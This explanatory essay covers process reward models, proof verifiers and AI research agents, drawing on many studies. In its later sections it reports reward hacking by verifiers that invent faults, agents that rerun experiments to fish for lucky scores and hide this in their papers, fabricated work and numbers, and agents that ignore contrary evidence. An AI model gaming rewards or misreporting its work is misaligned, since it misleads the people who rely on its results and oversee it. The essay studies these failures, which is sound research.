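Developers usually combine the step scores into one. Here the lowest score is 0.05, the average is 0.64 and the last is 0.90, so the combined score depends heavily on the method. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got their best results in *VersaPRM* by using the lowest score, which treats a solution as no better than its worst step.

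The combined scores can help choose among several solutions to the same problem. In weighted voting, each solution's score is the weight of its vote. Suppose three solutions give the answer 40% and score 0.2 each, while two give 25% and score 0.9 each. The answer 40% would win an ordinary vote, but 25% wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 0.6. Developers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

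Process reward models learn from labeled steps, and human labels are slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, a widely used set of training examples, was labeled automatically. Its method cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that this measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is correct. The crossed-out sixes would get a high score, because almost any continuation from 1/4 reaches 25%. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of process reward models on medical reasoning, notes that similar methods can also undervalue a sound early step when the solution later fails.

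### Early results in mathematics and science

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising the steps of reasoning with supervising only the final answer. On school math problems, both methods produced about the same share of right answers. But getting the steps right as well required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

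A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which made process reward models popular. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems, creating a dataset now known as PRM800K. Their process reward model chose a correct solution to 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model.

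The researchers also tested both models on recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, which were too new for the models to have seen in training. The process reward model chose a correct solution to 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. This is good evidence that the advantage extends to new questions, but weaker evidence that it extends to other fields, because all of these exams involve a lot of calculation.

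### Does law gain?

Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers compared ordinary voting with weighted voting. The weights came from either Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had learned from PRM800K's mathematics labels, or VersaPRM, which the researchers had also trained on labelled solutions from all 14 subjects in the test.

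| Subject | Ordinary vote | Weighted by mathematics-trained model | Weighted by VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| Health | 63.4% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| History | 49.2% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

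Training on mathematics helped in physics and chemistry but hardly at all in law. Zeng and colleagues tested five models trained on mathematics, and the one that did best in law gained 1.3 points, or about two of the 145 questions.

Law gained 7.9 points from VersaPRM, more than any other subject. VersaPRM had trained on solutions to 500 other law questions in the same format, so the gain shows that a process reward model can learn something useful about law from examples in law. It doesn't show that skill at checking mathematics carried over. Training on examples from the same subject is less certain to help outside law, since health gained only 2.1 points with 456 training questions.

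The source of the labels raises another doubt. A larger Llama model labelled the steps after seeing the right answer to each question and definitions of good and bad steps. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and agreed with 83% of its judgments that a solution was entirely correct. When the model judged the same solutions again without the answer or the definitions, agreement fell to 7%.

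Both changes happened together, so we can't tell which mattered more. If the missing answer did, the labeller may have been working backwards from the official answer instead of checking the legal reasoning. VersaPRM's training would then be closer to outcome supervision than it appears.

### Is it better to score the steps or the whole solution?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared process and outcome reward models on the same 14 subjects. They tested two versions of each, one that gives only a score and one that writes a critique before reaching a verdict. Each reward model had to choose the best of 16 solutions by the small Llama model.

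| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 57.5% |
| Process reward model, score only | 64.9% |
| Outcome reward model, score only | 64.9% |
| Process reward model, written critique | 64.3% |
| Outcome reward model, written critique | 70.0% |

In mathematics, where people had labelled the reasoning steps, the score-only process reward model beat the score-only outcome reward model, as Lightman's team had found. Across the 14 subjects, that advantage disappeared. The outcome reward model that wrote critiques performed best overall and improved results in every subject, including law.

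The winning model was instructed to verify the solution step by step and did so in its critiques, so its win is not evidence against checking steps. It differed from the process version in that its training examples had to agree with only one label, for the final answer. The researchers discarded critiques that disagreed with the labels, and there were more step labels to disagree with. As a result, the winning model learned from 171,780 critiques, compared with 94,156 for the process version, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the kind of supervision.

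Lee and colleagues think that long solutions are part of the problem. Suppose a process reward model wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject a solution. It will accept about 90% of sound five-step solutions but only 36% of sound fifty-step ones. Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove a more general version:

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

Error here means error in the logarithm of the solution's score. T is the number of steps, σ² is the average variance of the error per step, and 2kρ allows for errors in nearby steps that partly cancel out. An outcome reward model's error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T. In the experiments, process reward models did get worse relative to outcome reward models as solutions grew longer.

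Another explanation is that process reward models usually learn to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong, so they tend to reject solutions in which the mistake is later corrected. That would be a serious flaw in a tool for teaching error correction. In the mathematics test that Lee and colleagues used, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but ended with the right answer, and process reward models were especially poor at judging these.

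However, the researchers scored each judgment by whether the solution's final answer was correct. Their category therefore combines real recoveries with lucky answers such as the crossed-out sixes, and a process reward model is marked wrong for rejecting either. Part of the outcome reward models' advantage comes from this scoring rule. Someone who only wants the right percentage of vegetarians might accept lucky answers, but a journal editor or an appeals judge would not.

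The score-only process reward model also became much less accurate when the researchers deliberately reversed some of PRM800K's human labels. Label errors are likely to be a bigger problem in law and medicine because expert labels cost more there and developers often use a model's labels instead.

### Better transfer from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli avoided noisy labels by using problems whose steps a program can judge. In one of their puzzles, for example, an agent has to rearrange stacked blocks. An action can be impossible, as when another block is in the way, or it can be possible but make the goal unreachable. A planning program gave each action one of five marks:

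| Kind of action | Mark |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current state | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Will have to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Possible, but not part of a best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a best plan | 1 |

The researchers generated almost a million such steps, added most of them to PRM800K, and trained process reward models on the combination. They then tested the models on solutions in several subjects, where each model had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The F1 scores below combine a model's accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

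| Subject | Llama trained on PRM800K | Llama trained on PRM800K and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.3 | 44.4 |
| Physics | 30.7 | 42.1 |
| Chemistry | 27.3 | 36.4 |
| Biology | 25.0 | 36.6 |
| Medicine | 24.0 | 35.5 |
| Logic | 22.4 | 28.1 |

This is better evidence of transfer than VersaPRM's result in law, because the extra examples contained no biology or medicine and the test required finding errors, which a model can't do just by recognizing a likely answer. In a sample of 100 cases, Pisano and Navigli noticed that the models trained on planning were better at catching both invalid assumptions and calculation errors. They suggest that learning to check whether an action is possible makes a model more likely to check whether a step of reasoning is justified.

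The second model also trained on far more steps, which could explain the difference by itself. Adding the same number of mathematics steps instead would show whether it mattered that the extra steps were about planning. The scores are also still low, and the test did not include law.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a weaker effect of the same kind. Training on 20,000 artificial symbolic problems raised a model's F1 score for finding mathematical errors from 4.1 to 19.2. The paper also shows that accuracy on individual steps can overstate this skill. On the symbolic problems, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 57.5% of solutions.

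### Is checking a separate skill from solving?

If models learned to check by learning to solve problems, developers would have less need to supervise checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether they do, using reinforcement learning on mathematics. They rewarded some models for solving problems and others only for judging whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately the models then judged a different model's solutions.

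| Model | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems did little to improve the two smaller models' judgment. The largest model gained almost equally from both kinds of training, so the difference may not persist in bigger models, which the researchers did not test.

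Learning to judge also improved the models' own solutions, at least in mathematics. On six sets of problems, the models that had learned only to judge were about as accurate as those that had learned to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as much text.

But the reward depended only on whether the model's verdict was right, so a model could earn it by rejecting a wrong solution for a bad reason.

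### A verifier that invents faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, and a right answer wouldn't guarantee a sound proof, so the researchers needed a verifier that could identify what was wrong with a proof.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a basically sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The verifier had to write an analysis of each proof and give its own score. Its reward was

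reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends on the verifier's score but not on its reasons. Suppose a proof is meant to cover all whole numbers but leaves out zero, and the mathematicians give it 0.5. A verifier that overlooks the gap could claim that a correct step is wrong, give the proof 0.5, and earn the full reward of 1. Reinforcement learning would make such invented criticisms more likely. The proof's author would get a useless review, as authors do when peer reviewers object to baselines that are fine.

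Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's analyses according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier", whose own rating of an analysis, R_meta, became part of the verifier's reward:

reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

For the proof that leaves out zero, the two rewards might compare like this:

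| Verifier's analysis | Score it gives | Reward without second check | Rating from second check | Reward with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the missing case but calls it fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without the second check, the verifier gets twice as much reward for the invented fault as for a real one whose severity it overrates. The second check reduces the reward for the invented fault to zero.

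The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate, so the scores alone would not have shown the improvement. However, the meta-verifier provided these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Ratings from mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

The meta-verifier has the same weakness it was meant to fix. Its reward depended on matching the mathematicians' ratings, so it too could give the right rating for an invented reason. Adding a third model to check it would only move the problem again. The researchers argue that confirming a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This seems plausible for a missing case in a proof, but it may be less true of a complaint about a missing experiment,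 where the reader needs to know the field.

### Teaching the author to check its own proofs

The researchers next trained a proof-writing model, using the verifier's scores as a reward. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out a fault, so it had some of the necessary skill. This resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured.

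Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding honest self-assessment:

reward = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is high only if the model gives its proof the same score as the verifier does and the criticisms are real. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model correctly identifies it as worthless, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the scoring encourages the model to look for faults and, much more strongly, to repair them.

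The verifier and the proof writer then improved together. As the proofs got better, their errors became harder to find, and the proofs became new training material for the verifier. In the last two rounds, no person labelled the proofs. Instead, the verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no faults, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't say how often they matched.

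For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then rewrote the most promising proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
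| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores were good enough for gold medals. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human competitor got 90. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real errors in its proof. These results are some of the best evidence that a model can learn to check prose arguments, because people marked the final proofs. The researchers did not report how well the system would have done without the meta-verifier, so we don't know how much of its success came from penalizing invented faults.

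AI has come much further in mathematics since then. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI has published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit and says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

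A computer checked every step of the proof, so an invented justification would have failed. The result is strong evidence that AI systems can now produce sound reasoning on extremely hard problems, but weaker evidence of how well they can judge an argument that no program can check.

### When nobody has an answer key

DeepSeekMath-V2 gives some reason for optimism about other fields. Its proofs were in prose, and the original standard was the judgment of experts. In principle, a journal could use the same method. Researchers would score a sample of papers, other researchers would rate whether the criticisms in each review were real, and a model would learn from both.

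Process supervision may be needed most outside mathematics. Pan and colleagues argue that it is necessary where results are expensive or slow to obtain. A patient may recover despite a bad decision, and an investment can take years to pay off, so the outcome is a poor guide to the reasoning. But good step labels are also hard to get in these fields.

Attempts to find a general-purpose reward for good steps have also had little success. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a wide range of designs, including rules, other models' judgments and measures of uncertainty, none of which worked. The plausible signals for linear algebra were quite different from those for logic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained heavily on mathematics or code may still fail at scientific diagnosis or legal analysis.

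Giving a reward model sources to check against can make its step labels more reliable. MedPRMBench describes Med-PRM, which judges each step of a diagnosis against retrieved medical documents. Med-PRM's developers report that small models using this approach answered more than 80% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. A lawyer checks a citation in a similar way. This helps with steps that a source can confirm or contradict, but a source can't always settle whether an argument is persuasive.

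Experts also disagree about what counts as a good step. The justices in *Erie* disagreed about whether to decide the constitutional question, and lawyers labelling the opinion could reasonably give that part of Brandeis's argument different marks. A model trained on their labels would learn which view was more common among the labellers.

Even in mathematics, step labels are human judgments. For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman's team kept annotators whose labels agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Pisano and Navigli infer that up to a quarter of the final labels could be wrong, but that is the most the selection rule allowed, not a measured error rate. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that the dataset's labels are about 80% accurate.

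A process reward model trained on such labels learns to predict how an annotator would label a step. It can do this by checking the step or by recognizing what errors usually look like. Recognizing typical errors can be fairly successful because most steps are fine. In VersaPRM's training examples, 90% of the labelled steps were good, so a model could match most of the labels by approving every step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that current models often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible, and attributes this partly to the shortage of bad steps in training.

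### Learning where an error is from a verdict on the whole

Courts and journals rarely label individual steps. They usually reach a verdict on a whole decision or paper, which raises the question of whether a model can learn to locate errors from verdicts alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tested this in mathematics. Their model estimates, after each step t, the probability pₜ that the solution has already gone wrong. Training then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

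prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The weights wₜ give more influence to the steps where the model is most confident that there is an error, and α controls how much more. The researchers first tried using only the highest pₜ, but the model then made useful judgments only at the last step, because it had the whole solution by then. Spreading the weight over several steps made it judge the earlier ones too.

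Using only information about whether final answers were right, their model scored an average F1 of 40.2 at finding the first error, compared with 38.1 for the next best method of this kind. Pisano and Navigli list a score of 56.5 on the same test for a process reward model built from the same base model and trained on PRM800K's human step labels, so information about final answers is evidently a poor substitute for those labels.

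The gap nearly disappeared in another experiment. Jia and colleagues merged the human step labels for each PRM800K solution into a single label for whether the solution contained an error. At the best setting of α, a model trained on these merged labels located errors almost as well as one trained on every step label. This suggests that a model can learn to locate mistakes from one label per solution, provided that the label reflects whether the reasoning is sound.

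Retractions and overrulings could in principle serve as such verdicts. But a careful reader could find a mistake in every flawed solution in the experiment, and may not be able to find one in a paper retracted for invented data.

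## Do AI research agents change their minds when the evidence goes against them?

AI research agents are a useful test of whether a model's conclusions depend on evidence. An agent runs its own experiments, whereas a reviewer or a process reward model judges finished work. When a result contradicts what the agent wrote a few steps earlier, readers can see from its log whether it dropped the idea, tested it again or carried on regardless.

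### What agents do with their own results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a simulation of molecules or operating a microscope. In others the agent had to work out which metal ions a solution contained, how the resistors in a circuit were connected or what structure an unknown molecule had, for example. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each was run in two simple *scaffolds*, programs that pass a model's requests to its tools and return the results.

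To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers labelled the steps in a sample of the logs. A step could be a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update to a belief or a commitment to an answer. They also marked which steps depended on which, so a result that no later step used counted as ignored. The sample contained 619 logs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

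| What the agent did | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| Ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms are in each kind of position. The agent suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated that molecule's spectrum. One signal in the simulation came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The agent wrote that this ruled out an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors. An error in the simulation might put a signal in the wrong place, but it wouldn't explain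 the missing hydrogen atoms, because an isopropyl group always has six in that kind of position.

The 26% in the table is a share of all the logs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and needed no revision. The 68% includes logs in which the agent ignored only one result, which may not have mattered. Agents ignored evidence most often in the routine tasks (82% of logs), which they were best at, and least often in the tasks with something to discover (60%). The untested hypotheses are more worrying, because they were especially common in the tasks with something to discover (63%), where testing matters most. The study has no figures for human scientists doing the same tasks.

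Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the logs, including its own. On 25 logs, its labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (92.6%). That is reassuring, although an expert had revised the labelling instructions until the labels matched the expert's own reading. A bigger problem is that an agent can use a result without mentioning it, just as DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected planted mistakes, so some of the "ignored" evidence may have influenced the agents.

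The models are also old, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the skills AI research requires, so newer agents may handle evidence differently.

### Starting from a successful attempt

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they continue from a successful earlier run. They copied the first steps of such a run, or nearly all of it, into an agent's history and let the agent carry on. In a routine machine-learning task, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, or plan how to make a molecule, they improved only if the copied steps stopped one or two short of the end, when there was little left to work out.

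A good start was therefore not enough for these agents to finish a difficult investigation well. But they only read the successful steps and were not trained on them, so the experiment can't show what training on such records would do.

The paper concludes that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem and that developers will have to train the reasoning itself. In its statistical model of success, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. But both scaffolds were simple, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence about how much more elaborate ones would matter.

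### Removing or reversing the evidence

An agent can write a sensible analysis and still take its answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that a single log isn't enough to tell whether the answer came from the analysis or from memory, because two agents could behave identically on one set of data and differently on another. They therefore changed the data and reran the agents.

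Zhang and Li used 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. A question might ask which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another that supported a different answer. As a control, they shuffled the data in ways that should make no difference. Shuffling changed the agents' answers no more often than running the agents again did.

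*Evidence-grounded accuracy* counts a right answer only if the agent also passes two tests. When the evidence is missing, the agent must change its answer or say that the question can't be answered from the data. When the data support a different answer, it must switch to that answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
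| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset and still chose it as "the only option left". When the data supported a different answer, the agents gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%.

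Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where the evidence was missing and it changed its answer but didn't report that anything was wrong. Under a stricter rule that required agents to report the problem, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

The agents' prior knowledge seems to explain much of their behaviour. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but when they could see the names, they often didn't base their answers on the analysis.

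Outcome supervision on the unaltered questions wouldn't teach agents to change their minds, because they can get full marks by remembering the answer. Using language models as judges didn't solve this problem. The judges saw the original answer along with a condensed version of each analysis, and they usually gave lower scores to agents that followed the reversed data. They did better when Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data.

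### When should an agent keep its old answer?

A good scientist doesn't abandon a well-established fact because of one odd dataset. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of an answer, then finds data that would be ten times as likely if the only alternative were true than if its answer were. The odds in favour of its answer fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, so it should still be about 66% sure. Keeping the answer is reasonable, but the agent should report the conflict.

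In most of the runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. Caution about implausible data also can't explain much of the result, because agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary (67%). But they did register something, because when they had to report whether the data supported their answer, they claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they switched.

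The requirement to choose an answer partly explains the result when the evidence was missing. Once the researchers added an option to say the data were insufficient, the original answer received less than half as much credit as before.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophy paper, discusses agents that believe something while judging that they have no justification for it. The paper argues that an AI agent should not always give up such a belief, because whatever produced the belief may be more reliable than whatever assesses it. The agent that chose PECAM1 was in a similar position, since its answer was right even though it couldn't support it from the data.

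An agent can also reject a hypothesis too easily. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task in which DeepSeek V4 Pro made artificial data and reported that it had refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on them. The agent considered whether these data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed the possibility for reasons that didn't address the problem. An earlier version of its data had produced 100% accuracy.

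*Triage-PiEvo* (2026) notes that a surprising result can come from a real discovery or a faulty measurement. It proposes trusting a revised principle only after the principle passes independent tests on new cases.

### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents don't update their beliefs openly, software can require them to. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes one such system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of being true and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. The researchers tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atoms would favour, and why.

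In one run, a hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after the agent attached a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule shows what that change implies:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The odds fell from about 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent was treating the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The protocol records the change but doesn't check whether 2.8 is reasonable. The agent chooses the new probability and certifies that its own evidence is trustworthy.

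The protocol changed the agent's recorded steps. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that planned its work in the usual way, with three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on belief updates. The agent using the protocol followed new evidence with a belief update 78% of the time. Some of this difference is built in, because that agent used the same tool to attach evidence and update its belief.

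The researchers did not compare the quality of the two agents' answers, so there is no evidence that the protocol improved the results. Some beliefs did change a great deal. A plausible idea about electrons in one family of compounds fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and a refined version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may have favoured the right hypotheses or may not have tested them hard enough.

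*EvoSCM* (2026) provides better evidence that explicit hypotheses can help. Its agent chooses experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations, makes predictions that could turn out wrong, and checks each revised hypothesis against all the evidence so far. In three domains, it produced more accurate explanations and predictions than other agents did. But the agent does much more than record its beliefs, so the record alone may not have caused the improvement.

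### Dropping a theory without replacing it

Even an agent that gives up a false theory may not find a better one. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world and taught agents the theory that each visible object in it worked independently. The theory fitted the first examples exactly but then began to fail, because several objects could belong to one hidden individual, which used them in turn. Agents had 200 actions to investigate, then had to predict three readings after a change they had not seen.

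Eleven models dropped the false assumption in 46% of their attempts on average when they had to find the explanation themselves, but none proposed the hidden individuals. The 46% isn't comparable with the 26% that Ríos-García and colleagues found, because the theory taught in this world was always wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in their developers' own agent software. These agents made discoveries in more parts of the world, and one redefined the variables as the true theory required. Neither predicted all three readings within 200 actions, although a program scripted to collect the right readings needed only 39.

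Thinking of the right theory was only part of the agents' difficulty. When Li and colleagues gave them a general description of the hidden law, the agents requested three times as many interventions but made only about one more discovery out of a possible 18.

### Papers that overstate their results

An agent may recognize a weakness in its results and leave it out of the paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

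Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. If the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even though the method hasn't improved. Both agents recognized this problem in their logs, and it is the kind a careful reviewer looks for, but neither corrected it. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its paper mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

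Claude Fable 5.1, a later model that had probably seen the human method in training, tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. It changed its mind in response to evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The method works, so the fault was probably in the agent's implementation or experiments.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of research. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a good paper on each would have to show. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every proposal. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common reasons included describing work the agent had never done and reporting numbers that contradicted its own records.

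| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 |

A paper failed the check if it broke even one condition, but the agents knew the conditions in advance. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer models may report their work more accurately. However, GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own.

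Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work too leniently and rarely went back when an approach failed. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article, reports the same weaknesses in a system based on Claude Opus 4.8. The system had six days for each of two research questions but settled on its hypotheses too early. Researchers who had written papers on the same questions gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. However, the system caught some of its own fabrications.

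### Does an agent have to reason like a scientist?

A scientific result that people can check directly can be justified even if the process behind it was unsound, although Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a sound process is always necessary. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI-optimized program for part of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The program performed over 15% better than the best human versions. Engineers can measure its performance, so they don't need to know whether the AI tested its ideas properly. The same goes for a proof that a computer has checked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that these easily verified tasks are where agents have made progress.

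A system could also be reliable in ways that are harder to check. People trust a thermometer because its readings have been right, although it doesn't reason. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, small models learned to solve mazes after training on examples in which the steps came from a different maze, so useful steps needn't look like a sound human argument. Requiring a human-like process could even encourage imitation. If developers rewarded agents for logs with many tests and belief updates, the agents might learn to write those steps without using them to reach the answer.

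But the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested weren't reliable by this standard either. When they had to identify molecules or ions, their chance of succeeding on every attempt at a task fell below 5% within four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

Zhang and Li's test avoids much of this disagreement because it allows any method of analysis and checks only whether the answer follows the evidence. To be trusted, an agent would have to change its conclusions when researchers reverse the relevant evidence and keep them when the changes are irrelevant. It would also have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, on problems too new for it to have remembered the answers. Someone other than the agent should keep a record of every run, because readers can't tell how many runs failed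 if a paper reports only the best ones.

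## Can several checkers together correct what no single model catches?

Other people check researchers' work, so science doesn't depend on researchers to catch all their own mistakes or keep full records of their failures. Some philosophers and sociologists have concluded that error correction is something a group does, and that no single member needs the whole skill.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and reaching the same results as scientists elsewhere. Popper thought Crusoe's work would fall short of science because nobody else could check it or correct the prejudices that came from his own history. In his view, science can work even if scientists are as biased as anyone else, as long as rivals are free to test their claims in public.

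The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar point in a 1942 essay on the norms of science. He thought fraud was rare in science because scientists scrutinize each other's results, not because they are unusually honest. His norms require scientists to share their findings, evaluate claims regardless of who made them, and withhold judgement until the evidence is in.

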